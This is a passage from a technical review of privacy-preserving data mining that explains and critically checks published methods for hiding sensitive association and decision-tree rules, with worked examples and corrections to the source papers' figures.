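In the simplest version of the argument, the owner removes an item's support altogether. Suppose the secret sets are milk with bread, bread with eggs, and eggs with tea. The owner has to remove at least one item from each pair. Suppose also that the harmless sets pair each of these four items with a fifth, salt. Removing any of the four original items then destroys exactly one harmless set, so the owner does the least damage by removing the smallest group of items that includes at least one from every secret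 pair, for instance bread and eggs. Finding that group is the Hitting Set problem, so a fast way to hide sets with the least damage would also be a fast way to solve Hitting Set. Atallah and colleagues extend the argument to the realistic case, in which the owner edits individual purchases.

The result applies only to finding the solution that damages the data least. Hiding a set is easy if the damage doesn't matter, since the owner can keep deleting items until the set disappears. Most later methods therefore use a heuristic, a procedure that usually gives a decent answer but may miss the best one.

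The heuristic of Atallah and colleagues starts with the set to be hidden and repeatedly drops one item, each time keeping the smaller set with the most support, until a single item is left. It then deletes that item from the purchase where the deletion disturbs the fewest pairs. They tested this on databases of only ten purchases with 36 frequent sets. Hiding one set left between 28 and 32 of the other 35. A cruder method that deleted the set's items in turn left between 24 and 30.

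### Pushing a rule below a threshold

In *Association Rule Hiding* (2004), Verykios, Elmagarmid and colleagues used confidence as well as support, and let the owner add items as well as delete them. Their example has six purchases. The first three contain A, B and C, the fourth A and B, the fifth only A, and the sixth A and C. The thresholds are 33 per cent for support and 70 per cent for confidence, and the owner wants to hide the rule "if A and C, then B". Three purchases contain all three items and four contain A and C, so the rule has a support of 3/6 (50 per cent) and a confidence of 3/4 (75 per cent).

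Changing one item is enough to hide the rule. The last two columns of the table come from applying the same thresholds to every other rule the six purchases could yield. Eight of those rules were valid before the change.

| Change | Support | Confidence | Harmless rules lost | Ghost rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3/6 = 50% | 3/4 = 75% | – | – |
| delete C from purchase 1 | 2/6 = 33% | 2/3 = 67% | 5 | 0 |
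| delete B from purchase 1 | 2/6 = 33% | 2/4 = 50% | 5 | 0 |
| add C to purchase 5 | 3/6 = 50% | 3/5 = 60% | 2 | 1 |

Deleting B lowers the confidence more than deleting C, because C is also part of the rule's condition, so removing it shrinks both the numerator and the denominator. Adding C to a purchase that lacks B leaves the support unchanged and increases only the denominator. If N purchases fit the whole rule and M fit its condition, the owner needs the smallest number of additions k that brings N/(M + k) below the confidence threshold. Here 3/(4 + k) has to be below 0.7, so one addition is enough. However, that addition also raises the confidence of "if A, then C" from 67 to 83 per cent, making it a ghost rule.

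The same trade-off appeared on a larger scale when Verykios and colleagues tested five algorithms on synthetic databases of 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 purchases, hiding five or ten randomly chosen rules. The algorithm that adds items lost the fewest harmless rules but created thousands of ghost rules, which they called unacceptable. Three algorithms that delete items created only a few ghost rules. The fifth, which deletes the items of a secret set in rotation, created none but lost more harmless rules than any other when hiding ten rules.

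The low counts of ghost rules may be underestimates. Verykios and colleagues describe subtracting the number of lost rules from the change in the total number of rules, but a correct count would add that number instead. If a database has 100 rules, loses ten and gains five ghost rules, the total changes by −5. Subtracting ten gives −15, which looks like no ghost rules, while adding ten gives the correct count of five.

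The damage also depended on which rules the owner wanted to hide. The database of 50,000 purchases lost unusually many harmless rules, which Verykios and colleagues attributed to one secret rule with a support of 4.65 per cent. Every secret rule in the other two databases had a support below 4 per cent. Hiding a rule with more support takes more deletions, and each deletion can harm other rules. Verykios and colleagues also assumed that the secret rules had no items in common, because hiding one rule might otherwise bring back another that the owner had already hidden.

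### Question marks instead of false values

A false value can do harm outside the database. *Using Unknowns to Prevent Discovery of Association Rules* (Saygin, Verykios and Clifton, 2001) gave the example of a hospital that publishes altered records, from which a researcher might learn a false rule and use it in diagnosis. The paper proposed replacing the value with a question mark instead, a technique known as blocking.

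With question marks in the data, support and confidence become ranges. The lowest possible confidence is the smallest possible support of the whole rule divided by the largest possible support of its condition. The highest is the largest possible support of the whole rule divided by the smallest possible support of its condition. If the owner replaces B with a question mark in purchase 1 of the six purchases, the confidence of "if A and C, then B" ranges from 2/4 to 3/4. Saygin and colleagues count a rule as hidden once the lower end of its range falls below the threshold, and they add a safety margin.

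An owner who puts question marks only over items that are present achieves very little, because the recipient can assume that every question mark stands for an item and get the original data back. (This is cruder than Chang's restoration attack, which predicts each blank from the other columns.) Saygin and colleagues therefore recommend covering some absent items as well. Suppose the owner also puts a question mark in place of the missing C in purchase 5. The recipient now has four ways to fill the gaps:

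| B in purchase 1 | C in purchase 5 | Confidence of the secret rule |
|---|---|---|
| present | absent (the truth) | 3/4 = 75% |
| present | present | 3/5 = 60% |
| absent | absent | 2/4 = 50% |
| absent | present | 2/5 = 40% |

Treating both question marks as present, or both as absent, leaves the rule below 70 per cent. Only the true combination restores the rule. Each additional question mark doubles the number of possible combinations.

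The recipient doesn't have to try them all, though. It can list the rules whose highest possible confidence is above the threshold and treat each as possibly hidden. Saygin and colleagues acknowledged that a recipient who knows both thresholds and the safety margin can narrow the search to rules just below the limit, where the algorithm stops. They hoped there would be too many candidates to identify the hidden ones, advised owners to keep the margin secret, and left the question of how often this works to later research.

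The researchers tested their algorithms on a week of visits to Microsoft's website, about 22,000 records after cleaning, and hid five rules. The algorithm that lowers confidence had the fewest side effects, followed by the one that lowers support and then a simple baseline. All three use question marks only in place of items that are present, so a recipient could have undone the hiding by replacing each question mark with an item. They had not yet programmed the algorithm that covers absent items.

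### Why classification rules are harder to hide

Association rule mining evaluates each rule using that rule's own counts, so the data owner can find the effect of a change by recounting. A decision tree algorithm compares attributes to choose one for each node, and a small change in the data can alter that choice.

The ten credit applications from the start of this report show how this works. Employment was at the root with an information gain of 0.256, and earlier default had a gain of 0.144. Suppose the company changes one value, recording one of the refused applicants without a job as having an earlier default. The gain of earlier default rises to 0.322, and it takes over the root. The tree now yields these rules:

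- If an earlier default, then refused.
- If no earlier default and employed, then approved.
- If no earlier default and not employed, then refused.

Of the new tree's rules, only the one about approval was in the original tree. The old rule "if not employed, then refused" is gone from the tree, but its support is still 3/10 and its confidence still 3/4, so a program that lists associations would still find it. By the usual measures, the change removed two of the three original rules and created two ghost rules, yet the new tree gives every possible applicant the same answer as the old one.

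The competition between attributes can also work against the owner. In the sunburn table, when the owner withheld lotion values, the tree used height instead and still revealed Tony's class. Wang, Fung and Yu saw a similar effect in a set of Japanese credit applications in *Template-Based Privacy Preservation in Classification Problems* (2005). They suppressed one attribute completely and parts of two others, but C4.5's error rate stayed at 15.4 per cent because the classifier could use other patterns. This keeps the data useful, but an owner who removes one rule to conceal what the data predict may leave other rules that lead to the same conclusion.

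### Setting a limit on confidence

Wang, Fung and Yu avoided the competition by setting a limit that does not depend on the program. The owner writes a template that specifies a sensitive value, the attributes someone might use to infer it, and the highest confidence the owner will accept. The released table satisfies the template if no combination of those attributes indicates the sensitive value with higher confidence.

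In their example, a bank wants to release 24 customer records so that a data-mining firm can predict credit ratings. The firm must not be able to infer from job and country that a customer is a discharged bankrupt, meaning someone whose bankruptcy has ended. All the discharged bankrupts are among these ten customers, who all have good ratings:

| Job | Country | Discharged | Never bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
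| Trader | UK | 4 | 1 |
| Trader | Canada | 0 | 1 |
| Clerk | Canada | 1 | 3 |

Four of the five British traders are discharged bankrupts, so the confidence is 80 per cent, which exceeds the template's limit of 75 per cent. The bank can replace "trader" and "clerk" with one symbol for a suppressed job, and "UK" and "Canada" with another for a suppressed country. The ten customers then look the same, and the confidence falls to 50 per cent because five of them are discharged bankrupts. The firm loses nothing, since all ten have the same rating.

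This kind of suppression replaces a value throughout the table, not just in a single record as a question mark does, so it merges groups of records. The confidence in a merged group is a weighted average of the confidences in its parts, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Suppressing more values therefore never raises the highest confidence in the table. If the table still violates the template after every permitted value is suppressed, no amount of suppression will satisfy it.

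The algorithm starts from that extreme and works backwards:

1. It suppresses every value of every attribute that the templates name as a possible source of inference.
2. For each suppressed value, it calculates what would happen if it disclosed the value again. It rules out any disclosure that would break a template.
3. It scores the remaining candidates by information gain ÷ (privacy loss + 1), where the gain concerns the class the recipient wants to predict, and the privacy loss is the average rise in the highest confidence over the templates affected.
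4. It discloses the value with the best score and repeats the process until no permitted and useful disclosure remains.

The example limits confidence to 50 per cent and begins with 24 indistinguishable customers, five of whom (21 per cent) are discharged bankrupts. Disclosing "clerk" separates four customers, one of them discharged, and raises the highest confidence to 25 per cent. Disclosing "Canada" next does not change it. "Trader" must stay suppressed because four of the six traders (67 per cent) are discharged.

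Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on the Japanese credit data and on US census records, and measured errors on separate test records. They treated up to four of the most informative attributes as sensitive. Averaged over several confidence limits, suppression raised the error rate from 15.4 per cent by less than 1.1 percentage points on the credit data, and from 17.6 per cent by less than 0.8 points on the census data. On the credit data, deleting the sensitive attributes outright produced error rates 10 to 31 points higher than suppression did. The original census table contained 365 inferences with a confidence above 50 per cent, and the algorithm removed all of them when the limit was 50.

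This method gives the strongest protection of those in this section. A rule that uses only the attributes in the template can't exceed the confidence limit in the released table, whichever program is used to find it. But the owner has to name both the secret and every attribute that might reveal it. A recipient who also uses an attribute outside the template, such as the credit rating itself, may still find a rule with higher confidence. The template limits how confidently a recipient can infer a sensitive value, but it does not remove a particular path from a tree that predicts credit ratings, which the bank in this example wants to share.

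### Deleting or moving the records behind a rule

An owner can hide a particular rule by deleting whole records that support it. *Data Reduction Approach for Sensitive Association Classification Rule Hiding* (Natwichai, Sun and Li, 2008) applies this method to associative classification, which finds association rules whose conclusion is a class and builds a classifier from them. These rules must reach a minimum support, so the owner deletes records until the sensitive rule falls below that minimum.

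Deleting records has side effects, even though it never puts a false value in the table. Suppose a program searches the ten credit applications for rules with at least 25 per cent support and 70 per cent confidence, and the company wants to hide "if not employed, then refused". Deleting one of the three refused applicants behind the rule cuts its support from 3/10 to 2/9, or 22 per cent, which is below the threshold. The narrower rule "if not employed and no earlier default, then refused" depends on the same applicants, so it disappears too. The deletion also raises the confidence of "if no earlier default, then approved" from 6/9 (67 per cent) to 6/8 (75 per cent), making it a ghost rule.

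Because associative rules depend on counts, the owner can predict such effects exactly. *A heuristic data reduction approach for associative classification rule hiding* (2008) uses this to calculate the lost and ghost rules that each deletion would cause, without rerunning the classification program. A journal version, *Associative classification rules hiding for privacy preservation* (2011), proposes a greedy algorithm, which picks the best-looking deletion at each step and does not revisit its choices. This method does not work for C4.5, because the owner would have to find out which attribute C4.5 would choose at each split after each deletion.

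Another option is to keep the records and alter them so that they support harmless rules. Katsarou and colleagues (2009) edit the records that fit both sensitive and harmless rules, then build the released data from the records that support the harmless ones. Delis and colleagues (2010) designed a method for programs that learn rules by sequential covering. Such a program finds one good rule, sets aside the records that rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. The rules form a ranked list, and their order matters because the program applies the first rule that fits a new case.

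Dropping the records of a sensitive rule could disturb this ranking. According to Kalyani and colleagues' summary, the method instead spreads those records over the important harmless rules in proportion to their rank. Suppose the sensitive rule covers six records and three harmless rules cover 30, 20 and 10. The owner could rewrite three of the six to fit the top rule, two to fit the next and one to fit the last, which gives 33, 22 and 11. The sensitive rule then has no records, the table is as large as before and the harmless rules keep their order. However, the table now contains six false records, and the protection depends on the recipient also learning rules by sequential covering. The rewritten values could affect a tree-growing program quite differently.

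### Rebuilding the data from harmless rules

Natwichai and colleagues replaced the original table instead of repairing it. Once the owner has marked the sensitive rules, their 2005 method builds a new decision tree from only the harmless ones and generates a new table from the tree. They reported that this hid the sensitive rules completely and left the harmless ones intact. Their 2006 version also takes certain characteristics of the original data into account when it builds the tree. Both methods are for categorical data, where each attribute has a limited set of possible values.

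A path in a tree usually tests only a few attributes, so a record generated from it has gaps. Kalyani and colleagues (2017) concentrated on filling them. Their method has five steps:

1. Remove the sensitive rules from the list.
2. Count how many original records each remaining rule classifies correctly. They call this number the rule's capability.
3. Calculate the information gain of each attribute in the original data, and arrange the tests in each rule with the highest gain first.
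4. Combine the rules into one tree, starting with the rule of greatest capability.
5. For each path, generate as many records as its capability. Fill the gaps one attribute at a time: look up the original records that match the values so far, find the attribute on which they agree most, and copy its commonest value.

Their worked example has 30 records, six true-or-false attributes (A0 to A5) and two classes (C0 and C1). A learning program finds twelve rules, and the owner wants to hide the rule "if A0 is false and A1, A3 and A5 are true, then C1". Only one record supports it. The strongest harmless rule is "if A2 and A5 are false, then C0", with a capability of eight. A5 has the highest information gain, 0.18, so it goes at the root of the new tree, with A2 below it.

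This path yields eight records with A0, A1, A3 and A4 missing. Eight original records match the path. Six of them have A3 true and six have A4 true, the strongest majorities, so the program fills in both as true. Four of the eight originals also match these new values. Three of those four have A0 false and three have A1 true, so the program sets A0 to false and A1 to true. All eight generated records are therefore identical, although the eight originals included seven distinct records.

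The number of different records in the example falls from 27 to 11. Each step of the filling procedure copies a value from original records that match all the values already in the record, so the result is always an exact copy of some original record. Ten of the 11 are exact copies, and the other appears to be a misprint. The method in effect repeats some real records and drops the rest, which may hide a rule but doesn't protect the people whose records it repeats.

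The printed result contains a few slips. The capabilities add up to 28, but the rebuilt table has 30 rows because two rules appear to have produced one record too many. Two other rows contradict the rules they came from. Even so, the example is small enough to check what a recipient would learn from it. A tree grown by information gain on the rebuilt table, without pruning, needs only two tests:

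- If A5 is false, then C0.
- If A5 is true and A4 is false, then C0.
- If A5 and A4 are both true, then C1.

None of the eleven harmless rules survives in its original form. The repeated copies have removed the variety that made the longer rules necessary. The sensitive rule is also gone, but the new tree still puts the one record that supported it in class C1, because A4 and A5 are both true for that record.

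The new tree classifies all 30 rebuilt records correctly, but only 25 of the 30 original records, compared with 29 for the twelve original rules. When the two contradictory rows are corrected, the tree still classifies every rebuilt record correctly, but only 22 of the originals. An owner who measures accuracy on the rebuilt data could therefore badly overestimate how useful the data are.

### The 2017 experiments

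Kalyani and colleagues compared their method with the 2006 version of Natwichai's on four public data sets. They used four learning programs, C4.5 and three others, for a total of sixteen tests per method. In each test they ran the program, picked one of its rules at random as the sensitive one, rebuilt the data and ran the same program again. Both methods hid the rule in every test. The table gives the results for C4.5, with the numbers of harmless rules lost and ghost rules in brackets.

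| Data set | Rules at first | Original accuracy | Kalyani and colleagues | Natwichai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 84.15% | 83.98% (1 lost, 1 ghost) | 71.32% (4 lost, 1 ghost) |
| German credit | 103 | 85.5% | 84.9% (3 lost, 2 ghost) | 71.87% (16 lost, 3 ghost) |
| Congressional votes | 6 | 97.24% | 96.25% (1 lost, 0 ghost) | 68.62% (3 lost, 0 ghost) |
| Mushrooms | 25 | 100% | 100% (1 lost, 0 ghost) | 89.06% (5 lost, 2 ghost) |

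These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ in places from its text. For example, the text gives one lost rule and three new ones for the German credit data. The tables are more reliable for the new method, because their counts of rules before and after add up in all sixteen tests.

Over those sixteen tests, the new method never lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 percentage points, while the earlier one lowered it by between 6.6 and 51.5. On the diabetes data, the loss of 0.17 points with C4.5 is about one record out of 768. If the accuracy figures are sound, rebuilding the data hides a rule with very little loss of accuracy, and most of the improvement over the earlier method comes from filling the gaps carefully.

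There are reasons to doubt these results. Kalyani and colleagues describe no test on records withheld from training, and they do not specify whether they tested the second classifier on the original or the rebuilt records. In one test on the German credit data, accuracy rose from 84.2 to 87.6 per cent after they hid the rule. This would be surprising on the original records but natural on a rebuilt table full of repeated records. Their other measure of usefulness, the information gain of the attributes, also suggests larger changes than accuracy does. It shifted by 12 to 27 per cent on the diabetes data.

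The results for the earlier method also look odd. With one program, its accuracy on the diabetes data is 25.73 per cent. The data has only two classes, so reversing every prediction would give an accuracy of about 74 per cent. A result that far below chance suggests a fault in the data or the program more than a weakness of the method. It also contrasts with the 2005 paper, which reported no side effects but tested a different version.

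Hiding one rule picked at random may be easier than the task an owner faces in practice. Most rules in a tree with 103 leaves cover few records, so removing one of them can't change much. An owner is more likely to worry about a rule that covers many customers, or several rules that share conditions. The association-rule experiments had already shown that one secret rule with high support can multiply the losses.

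The tests also did not show whether the hidden rule could be found by other means, because each ran the same program before and after the data was rebuilt. A recipient could run the other three programs on data rebuilt to defeat C4.5, or list all the associations in the table. It could also use its knowledge of the method, for example by looking for combinations of values that ought to occur but don't. No test changed the attribute to be predicted, though the home-loan company might do so.

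## Hiding a leaf of a decision tree, 2015 to 2021

A research group in Greece tried to hide one leaf of a decision tree while keeping the real records and changing the data only as much as necessary. Rebuilding a table, by contrast, replaces every record to remove one rule. In *Hiding decision tree rules by data set operations*, Kalles, Verykios and Papagelis (2015) proposed record augmentation, which means adding invented records to the real ones. Kalles and colleagues later described the method in full.

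The method works on tables in which every attribute has two values and every record is either positive or negative. The data owner goes through the tree twice. The first pass, Swap-and-Add, starts at the sensitive leaf and moves up to the root. It changes the class of the records at the leaf and adds records to offset the effect of this change on the nodes above. The second pass, Allocate-and-Set, moves down from the root and fills in the attribute values that the added records still lack.

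### Changing the class and repairing the ratios

Relabelling the records at the sensitive leaf with the class of the neighbouring leaf removes the test that separates the two leaves. All the records that reach this test now have the same class, so the recipient's program makes a leaf there. But relabelling also changes the class totals at every node between the leaf and the root, which may change the tests that the program chooses higher up.

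The repair relies on the fact that a node's entropy depends only on the ratio of its two classes. Suppose a node has n negative records and a times as many positive ones. The share of negatives is then 1/(a + 1) and the share of positives a/(a + 1), so n drops out:

Entropy = −(1/(a+1)) × log₂(1/(a+1)) − (a/(a+1)) × log₂(a/(a+1)) = log₂(a+1) − (a/(a+1)) × log₂ a

A node with 16 positives and 8 negatives has a = 2 and an entropy of 0.918, and so does a node with 26 positives and 13 negatives. Replacing a with 1/a does not change the entropy, because entropy does not depend on which class is more common. A node with 11 positives and 22 negatives therefore also has an entropy of 0.918.

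In Kalles and colleagues' example, the sensitive leaf has five positive records. The table shows how the change affects two nodes above the leaf, X and its parent Y, and gives two ways to repair the damage.

| | X: positive / negative | Y: positive / negative | Records added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 / 8 | 48 / 16 | – |
| After changing five classes | 11 / 13 | 43 / 21 | 0 |
| Greedy repair | 11 / 22 | 90 / 30 | 56 |
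| Cheaper repair | 26 / 13 | 63 / 21 | 20 |

The greedy repair adds as few instances as possible at each node. X needs one class to outnumber the other by two to one, which takes nine more negatives. Those nine also pass through Y, which then has 43 positives and 30 negatives and needs another 47 positives to restore its three-to-one ratio. If the owner adds 15 positives at X instead, Y needs only five more. Kalles and colleagues themselves point out that this alternative requires fewer additions overall.

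The greedy repair also turns X from a mostly positive node into a mostly negative one. Its entropy is unchanged, but a recipient who prunes the tree at X will get the opposite prediction. Of the 120 records at Y, 61 are false, including 56 that were invented and five that have the wrong class.

Restoring a node's entropy does not restore the information gain of its test, because the gain also depends on the entropy and size of the two branches. If all 47 extra positives at Y go into the branch that does not lead to X, which had 32 positives and 8 negatives, the gain of Y's test rises from 0.016 to 0.238 bits. With the repair that adds fewer records, it rises only to 0.023. The owner could keep it at exactly 0.016 by adding 15 positives at X and 20 positives and 5 negatives in the other branch, 40 records in all, because both branches would then keep their class ratios and relative sizes.

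### Filling in the rest of each record

A record added at Y starts with values only for the attributes tested above Y. The owner has to choose the remaining values so that every test stays at its current node. The attribute tested at Y needs a higher gain than the other attributes there, but if it becomes too informative, it may replace the attribute tested above it.

Allocate-and-Set handles this one node at a time:

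1. Try sending all the added positives to one branch or the other, and likewise all the added negatives. That gives four combinations.
2. Take the combination with the highest information gain.
3. Move added records to the opposite branch until the gain no longer exceeds that of the test above.
4. Repeat the procedure in each branch, down to the leaves.

Suppose the owner adds k positives and sends i of them to the left. Kalles and colleagues prove that the gain is always highest at either the smallest or the largest possible i. The gain is the node's own entropy minus the average entropy of the branches. The node's entropy does not depend on i, and the average entropy of the branches is a concave function of i, so it is lowest at one end of the range.

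The third step is only a rule of thumb, because it compares two gains measured at different nodes. To replace the test above Y, Y's attribute must have the highest gain over all the records at that higher node, including those that never reach Y.

The prototype divided the added records evenly between the two branches at every node instead of using this procedure. In the example, an even split would send about 23 of the 47 positives from Y into X and change X's counts from 11 positives and 22 negatives to 34 and 22. This would undo the repair made in the first pass.

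Kalles and colleagues tested the prototype on 1,000 artificial records with five attributes, spread evenly over eleven rules. For each leaf, they counted how many invented records they would have to add to hide that leaf alone. The average was 67 per cent of the original number of records. Each rule covered about 90 records, so hiding one would take, on average, roughly seven invented records for every real one it covered.

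Hiding a leaf deep in the tree requires less change to the data than hiding one near the root. When Kalles and colleagues removed the rules with three or four conditions, the average rose to 73 per cent, with 10 per cent for some leaves and nearly 400 per cent for others. Without the rules with two or three conditions, it was 80 per cent. They explain that short rules involve few attributes, so hiding one heavily skews the statistics of those attributes. Short rules also tend to be the broad ones that an owner is most likely to want hidden.

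Kalles and colleagues report that the tree usually kept roughly its original form, but they give no figures for its accuracy or for how often the leaf stayed hidden. They expect the approach to work for programs that use the Gini index, another measure of how mixed the classes are, because it too depends only on class shares. They are less sure about programs that judge the tree as a whole.

### Restoring the ratios exactly

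The greedy repair looks only one level ahead. Feretzakis, Kalles and Verykios (2019), in *On Using Linear Diophantine Equations for in-Parallel Hiding of Decision Tree Rules*, consider the whole path before adding anything, and they require the original ratio rather than its reverse. A linear Diophantine equation has the form ax + by = c, where a, b and c are whole numbers and x and y must be too. It has solutions exactly when the greatest common divisor of a and b divides c.

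Their example is a tree grown from 1,000 records, with a sensitive leaf of nine positives. The nodes above the leaf's own test are N1, N2, N3 and the root, N4. N1 has 58 positives and 37 negatives, and changing the nine classes leaves it with 49 and 46. If the owner adds x positives and y negatives, the original ratio returns when

(49 + x) / (46 + y) = 58/37, or 37x − 58y = 855

The solutions are x = 67 + 58m and y = 28 + 37m, for any integer m. With m = −1, they are x = 9 and y = −9, which reverses the original change. The next solution, with m = 0, adds 67 positives and 28 negatives and is the smallest one that only adds records.

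The owner sets up such an equation for every node. Any record added at N1 also passes through the nodes above it, so neither x nor y can decrease from a node to its parent. The fourth column below gives the solution from Feretzakis and colleagues. The last column gives a looser repair that they did not calculate. All counts are written as positives / negatives.

| Node | Original | After changing nine classes | Exact repair | Approximate repair |
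|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 58 / 37 | 49 / 46 | 116 / 74 | 72 / 46 |
| N2 | 58 / 137 | 49 / 146 | 116 / 274 | 72 / 170 |
| N3 | 352 / 137 | 343 / 146 | 704 / 274 | 437 / 170 |
| N4 (root) | 541 / 459 | 532 / 468 | 1,082 / 918 | 626 / 531 |
| Records added | – | 0 | 1,000 | 157 |

The exact repair doubles every count. To see why, take a node with p positives and n negatives, N records in all, and let g be the greatest common divisor of p and n. The owner changes s positives into negatives. Reversing this change would restore the ratio and add no records overall. All other solutions differ from the reversal by m steps, each consisting of p/g positives and n/g negatives:

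x = s + m × p/g

y = −s + m × n/g

x + y = m × N/g

So the additions always come in multiples of N/g. The numbers 541 and 459 have no common divisor above 1, so g is 1 and N/g is 1,000. The owner has to double the table to hide even one record at this root.

The ten credit applications need fewer additions. The six approvals and four refusals have a greatest common divisor of 2, so applications must be added in multiples of five to keep the original ratio. To hide the rule about employed applicants with an earlier default, the company changes the one refusal under that rule to an approval, which leaves seven approvals and three refusals. Adding two approvals and three refusals brings the table to nine and six, which restores the ratio.

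A slightly different target can therefore require far fewer added records. Feretzakis and colleagues try a root ratio of 540 to 460 instead of 541 to 459. The greatest common divisor is now 20, so additions come in steps of 50. One step would be enough for the root alone, but repairing the lower nodes exactly requires 361 positives and 128 negatives. The smallest addition that includes these is 386 positives and 314 negatives, or 700 records.

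Feretzakis and colleagues also report 700, but they split it into 382 positives and 318 negatives. Their equation is 460x − 540y = 4000, but by their own counts the right-hand side should be 8000. The printed solution leaves the root with 914 positives and 786 negatives, which matches neither target. An earlier version, *On Using Linear Diophantine Equations to Tune the extent of Look Ahead* (2017), has the same error, which doesn't affect the total.

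Relaxing the ratio at every node reduces the number of added records far more than relaxing it only at the root. In the approximate repair, the owner works upwards and adds records of just one class at each node: 23 positives at N1, 24 negatives at N2, 71 positives at N3 and 39 negatives at the root. This takes 157 records instead of 1,000 and brings the share of positives at all four nodes to within 0.05 percentage points of the original. On the other side of the root, however, the share of positives falls from 37 to 34 per cent. Given these numbers, there seems to be little reason for an owner to want exact ratios. Feretzakis and colleagues suggest approximate ratios for later work.

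In another example, Feretzakis and colleagues hide two leaves at once, one with ten positives and one with five negatives. This again takes 1,000 added records, because that is the smallest possible addition for this root and it is enough for both leaves. Feretzakis and colleagues conclude that the method can handle several requests without any increase, but hiding the second leaf afterwards would take at least another 1,000 records, since the next table with the right ratio has 3,000. Kalles and colleagues had already argued that hiding leaves together never takes more additions than hiding them one after another.

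Feretzakis and colleagues demonstrated the calculation with a small program and used no real data. The equations cover only the class counts. The recipient's program may still choose different tests depending on how the owner fills in the other attributes of the 1,000 invented records, and the paper relies on Allocate-and-Set to fill them in.

### Moving records to the neighbouring leaf

All these repairs are necessary because the owner changes the class of some records. Kalles and colleagues had mentioned an alternative, changing the value of the tested attribute instead. *Using Minimum Local Distortion to Hide Decision Tree Rules* (Feretzakis, Kalles and Verykios, 2019) developed this into an algorithm called Local Distortion Hiding (LDH), which adds no records and never changes a class.

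The algorithm finds the test directly above the sensitive leaf and reverses the tested attribute in every record at the leaf, so that those records move to the other branch. The weak mode makes only this change. The strong mode also sets to "true" every attribute not on the path from the root, in all the records that reach the test.

The weak mode removes the test, but another attribute may replace it, as height did in the sunburn table once the lotion values were gone. The strong mode prevents this by making all the records that reach the node identical except for their class, so no program can split them, however it chooses its tests. This guarantee is broader than that of Swap-and-Add, which depends on the recipient's program using a measure based on class ratios.

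LDH needs no repairs higher in the tree because the altered records keep their class and still follow the same path down to the node. The class counts above the node stay the same, and so does the gain of every test on the path. Feretzakis and colleagues credit only their Diophantine method with a guarantee that each node keeps its entropy, but LDH has the same property as long as the owner doesn't alter the attributes on the path. The gain of attributes that compete with those tests can still change, because LDH alters some of their values.

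This hardly matters when it affects only a handful of records, but it can ruin the data when the rule is near the root. In the ten credit applications, the rule "if not employed, then refused" is directly below the root. The strong mode would turn all ten people into employed applicants with an earlier default, leaving the table useless for prediction. The weak mode would record all ten as employed. A tree grown from that table would refuse the one applicant with an earlier default and approve the other nine, three of them wrongly.

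LDH can also produce a merged leaf that still predicts the sensitive class. It does not change the records' classes, so the leaf predicts whichever class is more common among them. If that is the sensitive class, the recipient gets a rule with the same conclusion as the sensitive one and fewer conditions. Swap-and-Add avoids this by giving the sensitive records the class of their neighbours, so the new, shorter rule contradicts the sensitive one.

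In a story from *Inference Control in a Diabetes Data Set*, by Feretzakis, Mitropoulos and colleagues, an employee association surveys its members about their eating habits and health, and the company's management wants the answers. Mary Johnson, who has diabetes, leaves the question about it blank, but a tree grown from her colleagues' answers has a path that matches her habits and ends in "diabetic". Feretzakis and colleagues propose hiding that leaf. But if LDH merges it with a smaller leaf of healthy colleagues, the merged leaf still predicts "diabetic", and management can still infer Mary's condition. An owner who uses LDH should therefore check which class the merged leaf predicts.

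### Heart scans, chess positions and diabetes

Unlike the Diophantine method, LDH has been tested several times on public data. All the tests used J48, a version of C4.5 included in the free data-mining software WEKA. *Local Distortion Hiding Algorithm in Medical Data* (Feretzakis, Kalles and Verykios, 2020) also used CART, a tree-growing program based on the Gini index.

| Data | Records | Test that LDH removed | Errors before / after | Kappa before / after |
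|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart scans, 2019 | 187 | A2, which separated 2 records | 5 / 5 | 0.834 / 0.834 |
| Chess endgames, 2019 | 3,196 | A22, with 8 records | 37 / 39 | 0.9768 / 0.9755 |
| Chess endgames, 2019 | 3,196 | A28, with 8 records | 37 / 37 | 0.9768 / 0.9768 |
| Heart scans, 2020, J48 and CART | 187 | A15, which separated 2 records | 5 / 6 | 0.834 / 0.795 |
| Diabetes, 2021 | 520 | eight tests, one at a time | not given | 0.9878 / 0.9756 to 0.9878 |

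The test disappeared from the tree every time, and the measured loss was tiny. Feretzakis and colleagues also report that the rest of the tree kept its structure in the 2019 examples. At face value, these results are a great improvement on doubling the table, but the figures have several weaknesses.

The result printed for the first heart-scan example can't be right. The owner wants to hide a test on attribute A2 that separates one normal patient from one abnormal patient. The algorithm changes ten values, after which the two records agree on all 22 attributes but still have opposite classes, so any classifier must get one of them wrong. The original tree got both right, so if the rest of the tree is unchanged, the number of errors must rise from five to six. Yet all seven statistics in the paper are identical before and after the change. Perhaps the "after" column repeats the "before" column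 by mistake. The 2020 test on the same data, with a different pair of records, shows the expected extra error.

The chess results also contain impossible numbers. Several of the gain ratios after hiding are above 1, and one is 2.21. A gain ratio can't exceed 1, because C4.5 divides an attribute's information gain by its split information, which is the attribute's own entropy and the upper limit on that gain. The leaf may still have been removed from the tree, but Feretzakis and colleagues use these ratios to check whether another attribute might replace the hidden one, and that check needs correct values.

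The accuracy figures almost certainly come from the same records that the program used to grow the trees. None of the LDH papers discussed here describes a test on withheld records, and the trees printed in 2020 also support this reading. Before hiding, the J48 tree had two leaves with one record each, both classified correctly. Afterwards it had one leaf with two records, one of them misclassified, which accounts exactly for the rise from five errors to six.

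The heart-scan file was an odd choice for growing a tree. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection of data sets, divides the 267 scans into 80 for training and 187 for testing. Feretzakis and colleagues describe their 187 records as the training data, but the number matches the test file. According to Hugging Face's *SPECT heart data* (2001), a copy of the notes supplied with the scans, 172 of the 187 test patients are abnormal, so a program that labelled every patient abnormal would be right 92 per cent of the time.

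The notes also list results of 84 to 90.4 per cent for programs designed for these scans. The 97 per cent that Feretzakis and colleagues report is about what one would expect from a tree that has largely memorised its records. It is therefore a poor indication of how well the tree would classify new patients, before or after hiding.

In the 2019 tests, Feretzakis and colleagues made memorising easy by switching off J48's pruning and allowing leaves with a single record. By default, J48 prunes and requires at least two records in a leaf. With the default settings it would not have separated the two heart patients by A2, so a recipient who used them would not have found the rule that LDH was hiding.

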